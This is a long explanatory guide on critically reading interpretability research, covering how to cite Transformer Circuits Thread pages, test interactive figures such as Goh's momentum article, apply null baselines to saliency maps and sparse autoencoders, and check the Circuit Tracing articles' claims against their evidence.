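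- Turner and colleagues tried to reproduce a key result from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the Thread's first paper. They found it unexpectedly sensitive to details of training, and warned that researchers can end up interpreting "mirages" if the model is poorly trained.
- Turner, Jermyn and Batson reported that some features in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which the team had published only two months before, did not match their descriptions perfectly.

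Readers who rely on an older Thread paper should therefore search later updates for its title. The team deserves credit for publishing such admissions, but someone who reads only the original paper could easily miss them.

The suggested citations give the authors, title and year but no version number, so they don't identify which version was cited. The ready-made reference for pasting into other papers also puts "Transformer Circuits Thread" in the journal field, so a self-published page can look like a journal article in a list of references.

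To record the version they used, readers should note the date they read the page, save a copy as a PDF or in a public web archive, and keep the text of any correction note and the exact sentence they rely on. If a paper is on arXiv, its version number there identifies a fixed text. The date printed on a paper may not be enough to identify the version. The arXiv copy by Olsson and colleagues dates from September 2022 but still has the original date of 8 March 2022 on its first page. Readers of Distill articles can use the GitHub repository instead. Copies on other sites also help. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) published their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, separately on their own group's website, so readers do not depend on Anthropic for the text.

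| Type of page | What the authors claim | What checking is visible | How to cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article in Distill's Circuits thread | Early-stage exploratory research | Previous authors agreed to include it; readers can report errors on GitHub | The individual article, with Distill as the journal |
| Full paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread | A result or a supported hypothesis, often with stated limits | Acknowledgements and author contributions; sometimes outside comments, code or a change log | Authors, year and title, as a self-published web article, with the date read; add the arXiv version if there is one |
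| Informal or preliminary note | Intuitions, opinions or first results | Varies, so look for thanks, a named editor or later updates | As above, with "informal note" or "preliminary note" |
| Item in *Circuits Updates* | Remarks of the kind a colleague makes at a lab meeting | Often a named editor from the same team; occasionally a correction note | The item's own authors and title, the month of the issue, and the word "preliminary" |
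| Invited outside commentary | The signed opinion of named experts, sometimes with a replication | The commentators' names and backgrounds; the laboratory chose whom to invite | The commentators by name, with a note that the laboratory invited them |
| Summary on the company's main website | A short account for a wide audience | Any checking appears in the full article | Cite the full article instead, unless the summary's wording is the subject |

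## Using interactive figures to test a claim

Unlike a printed chart, an interactive figure may let readers try cases its authors didn't choose. For some claims, this is a quick way to check the authors' work without waiting for a replication. But it is also easy to move a slider, see the figure change as described, and become more confident in the claim without having tested it.

### What the controls allow

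The simplest controls change a number, such as the length of the steps a training program takes. Others let readers choose a single case to inspect. Distill used to advertise a figure about handwriting in which readers could feed examples to a neural network and watch its internal activity in real time.

Some figures let readers change the analysis itself. *Why Change My Design* (2023) describes Dragicevic and colleagues' explorable multiverse analysis, in which readers switch between several ways of analysing the same experiment. An ordinary paper reports one analysis, so readers may never know if an effect vanishes under other reasonable choices.

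Notebooks let readers test a claim most thoroughly, because they can edit the code. Distill's editors saw reading, interactive diagrams, notebooks and new experiments as a continuum, and wanted articles to make it easy to move from each to the next. Distill's reviewer form listed interactive diagrams and notebooks among the things that make results easier to replicate or falsify. But only about 3 per cent of people who viewed Distill articles with notebooks opened one, and some of them probably only looked at the code.

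### Goh's article on momentum

Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) is a good article to practise on, because readers can use its formulas to predict what its figures should show. It covers gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, which treats the network's error as a landscape and repeatedly takes a step downhill. The step-size, α, controls how long the steps are. Momentum adds a fraction, β, of the previous step to each new one, so β = 0 gives plain gradient descent. The article's opening figure has sliders for α and β.

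Goh derives his formulas for a simple landscape, a bowl that curves more sharply in some directions than in others. In plain gradient descent with step size α, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom in a given direction by 1 − αλ, where λ measures how sharply the bowl curves in that direction. With α = 1 and λ = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 10 per cent a step. If αλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. Momentum with coefficient β raises this limit from 2 to 2 + 2β.

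One of the figures follows three directions, with λ equal to 0.01, 0.1 and 1. According to Goh's formulas, the best step-size for plain gradient descent is about 1.98. Each step multiplies the three distances from the bottom by 0.98, 0.80 and 0.98 (ignoring which side of the bottom the program is on), so it takes about 230 steps for all three to shrink to a hundredth of their starting size. The best settings with momentum are α ≈ 3.31 and β ≈ 0.67, which in the long run multiply all three distances by about 0.82 a step.

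That evenness seems to be what surprised Goh. Distill's editors write that he found gaps in his thinking when he turned his mental picture of the problem into a working diagram, where momentum flattened the differences between directions in ways he had not expected. The formulas show that whenever momentum makes the program swing back and forth across the bottom, the swings shrink by a factor of √β a step, however sharply the bowl curves. An author can make a static drawing by working out a few settings, probably ones he already understands, but a working diagram has to calculate every setting the sliders can reach. The editors give only this one example, so it doesn't show how often building a figure teaches its author something.

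### How to test a figure

Authors choose a figure's opening settings and naturally prefer ones that make their point. So a reader should first move each control to both ends of its range. Goh's opening figure starts with β at 0.99, and the obvious comparison is β at 0, which shows what the same steps do without momentum.

The next step is to try cases that the text does not mention, especially near the edge of the claim. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs a mathematical proof on numbers the reader picks. One of its theorems states that if a whole number x is greater than 2, then x² − 1 is not prime. A reader can slide x down to 2, which the theorem does not cover. There x² − 1 is 3, which is prime, and the tool marks the steps of the proof that fail. The condition is needed because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and the first factor is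 1 when x is 2. The same approach works on claims about networks. If the claim is that a feature responds to years, a reader can try a price or a page number with four digits.

Writing down a prediction before moving the control also helps, because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards. In Goh's three-direction example, the largest λ is 1, so plain gradient descent should fail at any step-size above 2. At α = 2.5 and β = 0, the distance in the steepest direction should grow by half at every step. With β = 0.5, the step-size limit rises to 3, so α = 2.5 should work. If a slider does not go that high, a short program or a spreadsheet can do the same calculation.

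A failed prediction can be just as useful. If momentum multiplies every distance by 0.82 a step, it should take 23 steps to shrink them to a hundredth of their original size. When the program starts from rest, it takes about 45, because the distance in the steepest direction first grows to nearly four times its original size. Goh notes beside the figure that the best settings give the fastest convergence only in the long run. Many readers would pass over that sentence, but those who had predicted 23 steps would have to work out what it means.

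### What the figure is running

A test is only as good as the calculation behind the figure's controls. Some figures run a real model. *exploRNN* (Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues, 2020) describes a teaching page that trains recurrent networks, an older type of network for sequences such as text, in the reader's browser. The page uses small networks and simple data so that training finishes in minutes instead of days. The reader sees real training, but a large network may behave differently.

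Goh's figures run the real training method on a simplified problem, a bowl-shaped loss landscape. Readers can use the sliders to confirm that momentum behaves as he claims on the bowl, but not to check whether a real network's landscape is similar enough. Goh argues that the bowl reproduces how momentum behaves locally in real problems. He may well be right, but the evidence has to come from experiments on real networks.

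Other figures only look up stored results. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) describes an article about climate policy whose controls allow 22 combinations of settings. Conlen ran the climate model on all 22 before publication, which took just under an hour on a laptop. This is a sensible way to handle a slow model, but a reader who wants to try another combination has to find the model and run it. Figures about Claude models almost certainly use stored results too, because Anthropic does not release the models and a reader's browser cannot run them. Someone at the company has therefore chosen every case on the page.

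Some interactive figures cannot test the claim they illustrate. *ViviDoc* (Tang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slider that changes a circle's radius while the page displays the circumference divided by the diameter. The answer is always about 3.14159, but the page calculates the circumference as 2πr, so it would give this answer even if the claim about real circles were false. The figure is still fine for teaching. Before relying on a figure as evidence, a reader should ask what it would look like if the claim were false. Goh's figures do test the claims, because they run the training method step by step and the formulas separately predict the outcome.

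The caption or the linked code should explain what a figure runs. If neither does, you can often tell from the controls. A short menu or a slider with a few fixed stops suggests that the figure shows stored results. A box that accepts any text suggests a live model, though possibly a smaller one than the article discusses.

Readers should also find out who chose the examples and the range of each control, even when the model is live. Someone who opened the code of Goh's first figure found that the program always starts from the same point and takes 150 steps, whether or not it has reached the bottom. With 50 steps or fewer, they struggled to find settings that got the program close to the bottom and kept it there. The landscape in this figure is a curved valley instead of a bowl, so the formulas are only a rough guide to it. These details don't undermine Goh's argument, but most people who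 moved the sliders would not have known them.

### Whether interactive articles improve understanding

The main review of the format is *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, by Hohman, Conlen and colleagues (Distill, 2020). They examined more than sixty interactive articles and identified five benefits: connecting people with data, making systems playful, prompting readers to reflect, personalising the reading, and reducing mental effort. The evidence for these is mostly research on learning in general, such as the finding that people learn better when they explain material to themselves. Few studies have tested interactive articles directly, as the researchers acknowledge. Large publishers are reluctant to share their data, and readers in a laboratory may behave differently from readers at home. The New York Times reported that only a fraction of its readers interact with such graphics,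 and suggested that designers should use less interactivity.

Hohman was more positive in an interview with the digital journalism site Storybench, where he spoke of "a moderate boost in information retention". Conlen, his co-author, has recorded more than 50,000 visits to three interactive articles. The logs show how people scrolled and which controls they used, but not whether they learned anything. Conlen writes that the field has no clearly defined way to measure whether such an article is effective.

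Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *!nteractivesPub*, a short paper for the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, compared an interactive article with a PDF of the same text and figures. They randomly assigned sixteen adults to one version or the other, eight to each, and then gave them a questionnaire. Average perceived comprehension was 4.24 out of 5 for the interactive version and 3.87 for the PDF, and the authors report that the difference is statistically significant, with p below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format made no difference.)

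Anyone can check this with the reported numbers. The standard deviations, which measure how much readers within a group differed, were 0.50 and 0.60, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(0.50²/8 + 0.60²/8), or about 0.28. Dividing the difference, 0.37, by its standard error gives a t of about 1.3, which corresponds to a p of about 0.2. With groups this small, t has to be about 2.15 to reach p = 0.05, so the groups would have had to differ by about 0.6 points.

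The authors may have printed a wrong standard deviation, but this is unlikely, because the printed averages, standard deviations and group sizes produce exactly the effect size they report, 0.63. Only the p-value does not fit. Another p-value in the paper has the same problem. Among the eight interactive readers, those who explored more kinds of content also felt that they understood more, and the authors report a correlation of about 0.40 with p below 0.05. With eight people, the correlation has to be about 0.71 for p to fall below 0.05. The study is about equally compatible with a real benefit of moderate size and with no benefit.

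Even a significant result would not have shown that readers understood the paper. The questionnaire asked whether they found it difficult, whether such articles looked like an unfamiliar language, and whether scientific language intimidated them. A reader could answer no to all three and still have misunderstood the paper. *Diffusion Explainer* (2023) has the same limitation. Its participants rated an interactive page about an image generator as clearer than a blog post on most concepts, but these ratings were opinions, not test scores.

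Bäuerle and colleagues divided 37 learners between exploRNN and a text on the same material. The text group did better on recall, and the groups did not differ significantly on comprehension or on applying the ideas to new problems. The exploRNN group nevertheless found the material significantly easier, so finding an interactive article easy is not a reliable sign of having understood it. In their abstract, the researchers describe exploRNN as particularly helpful for deeper understanding, which the test results support weakly at best.

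The best evidence that interactive figures help readers comes from Kambhamettu and colleagues, who compared their explorable proofs with an ordinary written proof plus a chatbot. People who used the explorable version gave more correct and more detailed answers to questions about the proofs, and an instructor preferred their descriptions. The study had only 16 participants, and Kambhamettu and colleagues write of "potential advantages". They also mention Alcock and Wilkinson's earlier e-Proofs, which were annotated videos of proofs. Students liked the e-Proofs, but researchers measured no gain in comprehension. A plausible explanation for the difference is that students only watched the e-Proofs, while the explorable proofs let them try their own numbers, but the two studies also differed in almost everything else.

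Livelier figures don't necessarily help people learn more. *Juicy or Dry?* (Campos, 2025) compared plain and lively versions of three interactive infographics. The lively versions had sounds, bouncing objects and particles. In one infographic, readers stack a burger and see its calories add up. The lively burger had the highest engagement score of the six versions, but people who used the plain one got more answers right. The differences across the study were mostly small.

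None of these studies tested whether interactive figures make readers better at noticing false claims, which is the ability readers of unreviewed research need most. Current evidence gives no reason to assume that the figures help with this unless readers deliberately use them to test a claim.

### What polish tells a reader now

A polished interactive page used to be evidence that somebody had spent a long time on it. Distill's editors put up to 80 hours into a single article, on top of the authors' own work. Greydanus drew his diagrams in Illustrator and programmed his demonstrations himself. Conlen compares making such an article to building a website, and points out that even correcting a sentence could mean installing software and editing code. This effort didn't show that the article was right, but authors who had spent weeks illustrating a result had many chances to notice problems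 with it, and they presumably thought it was worth the trouble.

AI systems have weakened this inference considerably. ViviDoc, the system behind the circle example, takes a topic such as "What is Bernoulli's equation?" and produces a page with text and working figures. One AI agent plans the page, and others write the text, program the figures and check the output. People can edit the plan but do not have to.

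In *Demonstrating ViviDoc*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of ViviDoc with no human editing. Three experts rated 20 pages on ten topics without knowing how the pages had been made. ViviDoc's pages scored 4.17 out of 5 for content richness, 4.00 for interaction quality and 3.73 for appearance. Pages that the same AI model wrote from a single prompt scored between 2.07 and 2.40. The test was small and included no articles by people, so it does not show that ViviDoc can match a good Distill article. But experts can now rate a page 4 out of 5 for interaction even if nobody worked hard on it.

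It also doesn't mean that anyone checked the content. ViviDoc's checking agent verifies that the page's code is valid and that no part is missing, and an early version also checked whether the text was coherent. The experts did not score factual accuracy, so a page with a well-designed slider and a wrong equation could have scored well.

Figures that are quick to make may still be good for readers. Conlen thinks one reason interactive articles aren't more common is that they are so hard to make, and authors who can produce an interactive figure in an afternoon have less excuse for publishing only a static one. The value of such a figure depends on whether it uses the study's real data or model, which a reader can check in the published code. If the code contains only a formula that reproduces the authors' conclusion, the figure only illustrates that conclusion.

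### When the code stops working

Conlen warns that web technologies change so quickly that an interactive figure may break within a few years. Readers can no longer use a broken figure to test the claim, but the breakage is not evidence against the claim. Notebooks can also break because they rely on other people's software, and newer versions of it may not run the old code.

Saving the page as a PDF preserves the wording but usually freezes each figure in its current view, which is the authors' default if the reader has not touched the controls. The Parametric Press, a digital magazine that Conlen co-founded, has a better solution, which is to publish each article with a web archive file that readers can download and replay without the original site. Conlen's publishing software produces a PDF and other versions from the same source as the web page, and the static versions include extra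 pictures of states that readers could have reached with the controls. Wang and colleagues instead put a scannable code in the PDF wherever the web version has a video or a demonstration. The codes work only as long as the linked material exists, and the group's system allows authors to use demonstrations hosted on outside sites such as the games platform Itch.io.

Some figures send the reader's input to a model on the laboratory's server. If the laboratory switches the model off, the controls remain but no longer produce results, even in an archived copy. A reader who relies on a figure should therefore take a screenshot of the result, write down every setting that produced it, and download the code and data while they are still available.

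## Judging evidence that consists of examples and pictures

In many thread articles, the main evidence for a claim is a set of examples, such as the ten sentences that most strongly activate a feature, or a picture of the connections between a few neurons. Such evidence has no error bars or significance tests, so researchers from other fields often distrust it. Two members of Anthropic's team have defended it in writing. Other groups have tested how easily people and automatic scoring systems find convincing patterns that mean little or nothing.

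### The case for looking before measuring

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn draw on the history of science. Biologists discovered cells by looking, many decades before doctors could count white blood cells in cancer research. Chemists recorded the bright lines in the spectra of elements long before Bohr used them to work out how electrons behave in atoms. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is still at the looking stage, because researchers disagree even about whether it makes sense to describe a network in terms of features. This still seems right two years later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

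The essay mainly criticizes summary statistics, single numbers that each stand for a lot of data. The standard example of how they can mislead is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly identical averages, spread and correlation that look very different on a graph. One is a rough line, one is a smooth curve, one is a perfect line with a single stray point, and in the last all the points but one sit in a vertical stack.

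A researcher can also measure the wrong thing well. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it rigorously, with line plots and error bars. The error bars show how precisely the metric was measured, but not whether it tracks the property. Their example is their own team's attempt to change how it trained sparse autoencoders by using tanh regularization. The summary statistics looked very promising at first, and the team realised they were misleading only when it inspected the features themselves. The essay describes this single case in one sentence, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often it does.

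Mature fields can rely on single numbers because they already know which explanations are worth considering. Physicists with two theories of gravity can look for a measurement for which the theories predict different values. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to know why the Sun shines had no such set of explanations to test, since nobody knew about nuclear reactions, and no single measurement would have suggested them. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are in the same position and need to see a lot of raw data before they know what to test. Researchers still tend to use single numbers out of habit. Line plots need them, and a researcher who presents results in a familiar format is unlikely to be accused of not doing science.

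### The signal of structure

Without significance tests, researchers need another way to tell whether a pattern is real. Olah and Jermyn propose the *signal of structure*, a pattern in the observations that must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet, because neither the measurement nor any other source could have produced it. They compare it to an informal version of statistical significance, in which the pattern is too complex to be noise.

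Their first example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells, from his *Micrographia*. A faulty microscope can produce a flare or a distortion, but not rows of neat compartments. Another is a picture from Distill's Circuits thread of the weights (connection strengths) between curve detectors in InceptionV1. Curve detectors are neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Olah and Jermyn say that the weights form a pattern too complex to be noise. They add that such examples would count even if the researchers had cherry-picked them. Cells would still exist even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull things and not reported them.

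A cherry-picked example can show that something exists, but not how common it is. One clear circuit proves that a network can contain a clear circuit. If the researchers looked at a hundred others and couldn't make sense of them, readers need to know that before they accept that networks are made of understandable parts.

A real pattern can also have the wrong explanation. Hooke saw the empty cell walls of dead cork, and nearly two centuries passed before biologists concluded that all living things consist of cells. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that people could argue over the interpretation of the curve detectors. They also warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work.

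The word "cannot" makes their definition hard to apply, because a researcher has to think of every other source a pattern could come from. Olah and Jermyn's own counterexample is the saliency map, which highlights pixels in an image. Some of these maps look highly structured, but most of the structure may come from the photograph. They conclude that a striking appearance is not enough and that researchers need some other argument or experiment, but not that the maps are worthless.

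### Saliency maps on a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already run such an experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. They redrew the saliency maps along the way. A map that explains what the network learned should lose its structure as the weights are replaced.

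Researchers scrambled parts of an image-recognition network to test whether the maps meant to explain its answers would change. The maps changed for the plain gradient, which measures how much the network's answer changes when each pixel changes slightly, and for a method called GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed the test, because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so that the networks could only memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

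Two other methods produced maps of a bird photograph in which a viewer could still make out the bird after several stages of scrambling. But when the researchers ranked the pixels from most positive to most negative, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost at once. The measurement showed a change that was easy to miss by eye, the reverse of what happened with tanh regularization.

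The reason is easy to see for the simpler of the two methods, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their products are also zero, and the map will show the shape of the digit even if the gradients are pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues also tried an edge detector, a standard filter that outlines objects without using a network. Its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will probably take the outline as confirmation.

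A failed test of this kind still needs interpreting. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the task. In its experiment with constructed images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, the plain gradient and Guided BackProp both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The task probably matters because, in a photograph of a single bird, a good explanation and a useless one will both outline the bird. A null baseline is informative only if a correct explanation would look different from the artifact.

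### One neuron with three meanings

Text examples have a similar problem. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied single neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, by finding the sentences that activated each one most. In a large set of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so it looked like a neuron for songs. In Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, the top examples were about people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

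All nine sentences that the researchers quote also contain a proper name, so a reader could propose proper names as a fourth explanation. That might be right, but proper names are so common that nine sentences are very weak evidence for it.

Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences to find out how general the problem was. Some sets were the top ten sentences for a neuron, and others were the top ten for a random direction, meaning an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The rest were random sentences, and the annotators did not know which sets these were. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons (80 per cent), 27 of the 33 random directions (82 per cent), and 4 of the 29 random sets (14 per cent). Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections of text.

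The patterns were real, since random sentences rarely had them. But an arbitrary mixture of neurons produced them just as often as a single neuron did, so finding one is almost no evidence of what the neuron does. The researchers think this is mainly because BERT places similar sentences close together. Similarly, the ten most easterly addresses in a city are probably in one neighbourhood with similar houses. That doesn't make "east" mean that kind of house, since the ten most easterly addresses in another city will look quite different.

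The annotators contributed to the problem as well. One of them found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the whole range of each BERT neuron's activity, not only its top ten sentences, and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as the activity rose. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words they tested within a single collection of text, but of only 1.9 per cent across all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, and they do not conclude that BERT's neurons are meaningless. But it is a small share, so a convincing top ten from one collection may not reflect a pattern that holds in the others.

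### Good scores from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that appeared to track the emotions in the pictures, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the model showed plenty of internal activity that correlated with whether a review was positive, with p below 0.05. This was expected, since about one in twenty unrelated measurements will pass that threshold by chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons would probably remove these correlations.

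Their other result is harder to dismiss. A probe trained on the random network's activity could predict the sentiment to some extent, presumably because even a random network passes on information about which words were in the sentence. The information was there, but the untrained network had not learned to use it. The paper lists similar findings for most families of interpretability methods, including some that rely on interventions.

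Sparse autoencoders, which produce many of the features in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of open language models and on copies of those models with random weights. Another AI model then described each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the words on which the feature was active. For the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. A control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared scored near chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure.

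Anthropic's researchers had made a similar comparison in 2023, in their first long article on sparse autoencoders, and their scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. A null baseline on a toy model may therefore be weak evidence about a large one.

The random networks lacked abstract features. Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature was active on many different words or on only one or two. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in the later layers, while in the random ones they mostly stayed tied. A description such as "active on the word *bank*" can be accurate for a feature in a random network. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have found something in a trained model, but they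 stress that they are not claiming the autoencoders find nothing there.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder. Each feature has a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. In two baselines they fixed one of these at random and trained the rest, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. They also did as well on an intervention test, which measures whether researchers can make precise changes to the model by editing features (0.73 against 0.72). Interventions need a null baseline too, because if editing partly random features works just as well, a successful edit is not evidence that the features are the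 model's own.

The third baseline is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. So the near-tie may partly reflect what the autoencoder learned.

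Their experiment with artificial data is cleaner, because they put in the 3,200 features themselves and knew the right answer. In the more realistic version, the autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. This is much better evidence than the tanh case for Olah and Jermyn's point about metrics. But the salmon and the song neuron count against relying on inspection alone, and in all these studies a comparison exposed the mistake.

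### When several explanations fit

Even if an explanation passes every test, other explanations may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first.

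The researchers tested two such recipes by intervening on the neurons that supposedly stored an intermediate step. Both recipes passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. The researchers also started from circuits instead of recipes, and found 85 that computed XOR without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000. When they repeated this with other small networks, the typical number of interpretations grew from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five.

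These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because Méloux and colleagues count the same recipe in a different set of neurons as a separate explanation. The networks are also tiny. When the researchers trained them on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model does far more tasks than that, so it might have fewer explanations. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models may be different, but think anyone who believes this should have to show why.

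More than one explanation can fit the same examples and pictures. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any of them that works. But articles about circuits usually claim to describe how the model actually reaches its answer, so a reader can ask which other explanations the authors considered and what ruled them out.

Peer review does not necessarily answer this either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour, each credible by itself. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that nobody could compare them directly because their methods differed.

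### Four questions for one picture

A reader can put four questions to almost any figure that presents examples:

- **Could the method or the input produce this pattern without the model having learned anything?** It helps to imagine the same figure made from an untrained network, or from the input alone.
- **Did the authors run a null baseline?** If they did, it should be one on which a wrong explanation would actually score worse.
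- **How did they choose the examples?** Examples drawn at random from a feature's whole range of activity are worth more than its top ten, and examples from several kinds of text are worth more than examples from one.
- **Does the explanation predict what an intervention will do?** Anthropic's long articles of March 2025 report many such tests. The intervention should also work better than a random change of similar size.

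The curve detector picture that Olah and Jermyn chose is a good example to practice on. Each tile shows how strongly a curve detector in one layer influences a curve detector in a later layer, from each nearby position in the image. When the two detectors prefer curves at similar angles, the positive weights trace out a curve, and when they prefer opposite angles, the weights along that curve are negative. The thread concludes that the later neurons assemble long curves out of shorter ones.

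The pattern almost certainly comes from what the network learned. The figure shows the network's weights and involves no photograph, so the structure can't come from an input image, as it can in a saliency map. There is also no need to run an untrained network as a baseline, because its weights are random numbers and a picture of them would look like static.

The choice of examples is weaker. The authors picked these neurons because they had already identified them as curve detectors, and they arranged the tiles themselves. This doesn't affect the claim that these particular neurons connect in an orderly way, but the picture provides very little evidence about the network's other neurons. A second figure showing randomly drawn neurons in the same format would have been much better evidence of whether the approach could work for the whole network.

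Testing this interpretation requires changing the network. If the later neurons assemble long curves from short ones, removing the positive weights between them should make them respond much less to curves, and removing the same number of other weights of similar size should matter less. A harder test is to write the weights by hand, using only the explanation, and see whether the result behaves like the original. A later article in the thread describes curve detectors built this way, so readers can check the explanation against that article as well as the picture.

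## Checking a long article's claims against its evidence

A long article is harder to check than a single picture, because its main claim usually depends on a chain of steps, and the weakest one may be in a footnote or an appendix. Two articles that Anthropic's team published on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* on 27 March 2025 are good for practice. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for drawing a diagram of the steps that lead a language model to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The two teams are almost the same people, and in the methods article they thank 35 others, including Neel Nanda and Yoshua Bengio, for reviewing an early version.

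### A reading order

Reading both articles from top to bottom takes many hours, and anyone who does so will have seen about ten successful case studies before reaching the main discussion of limitations. This order works better:

1. Read the introduction, and copy out the claims you might want to repeat in the authors' exact words.
2. Read the limitations next, even though most of them come near the end.
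3. Read the method until you can say what each step does and what it leaves out. Skip the training recipes.
4. Read the one case study that carries the claim you care about.
5. Open the appendices that explain how the authors tested that case, and leave the rest.

In their introduction, Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" before it answers. Soon afterwards, in a note on their approach, they write that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their examples "existence proofs", admit that the sample is biased, and say they cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. "Routinely" is therefore too strong a word, given the note. The quarter is also a rough judgement about prompts the team chose, so the share may well be lower for arbitrary text.

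### How the method works

A transformer processes text in layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a bank of neurons that works on one token at a time. MLP neurons are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with features and leave attention as it is.

The first step is to train a *cross-layer transcoder*. A transcoder reads the activity going into an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity it reads. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads at one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and every later one.

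Training balances two penalties. The first is the squared difference between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, added up over all layers. The second is λ·tanh(c·w·a) for each feature, where a is the feature's activity and w is the size of its output weights. The researchers set the constants λ and c. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second penalty roughly counts the active features and barely depends on how strongly each one is active. A higher λ gives fewer active features and worse predictions.

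The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The largest transcoder for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5 per cent.

Next, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions to make the *replacement model*. For 18L, its most likely next word matched the original model's in about 50 per cent of cases. The test covered only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. That filter removed the easy words, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. But nearly all the findings are about Haiku, not 18L, and Haiku's transcoder has almost twice the error.

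A model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor guide to it, and its errors grow from layer to layer. So for each prompt they study, the researchers build a *local replacement model*. They record the transcoder's error at each layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also fix some scaling factors and the attention patterns (which earlier words the model looks at, and how much) at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly.

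The corrections guarantee this exact match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. Similarly, a straight line can touch a curve at one point and then move away from it. Ameisen and colleagues make the same comparison, and say that the two models may reach the same answer by different mechanisms.

### Drawing and simplifying the graph

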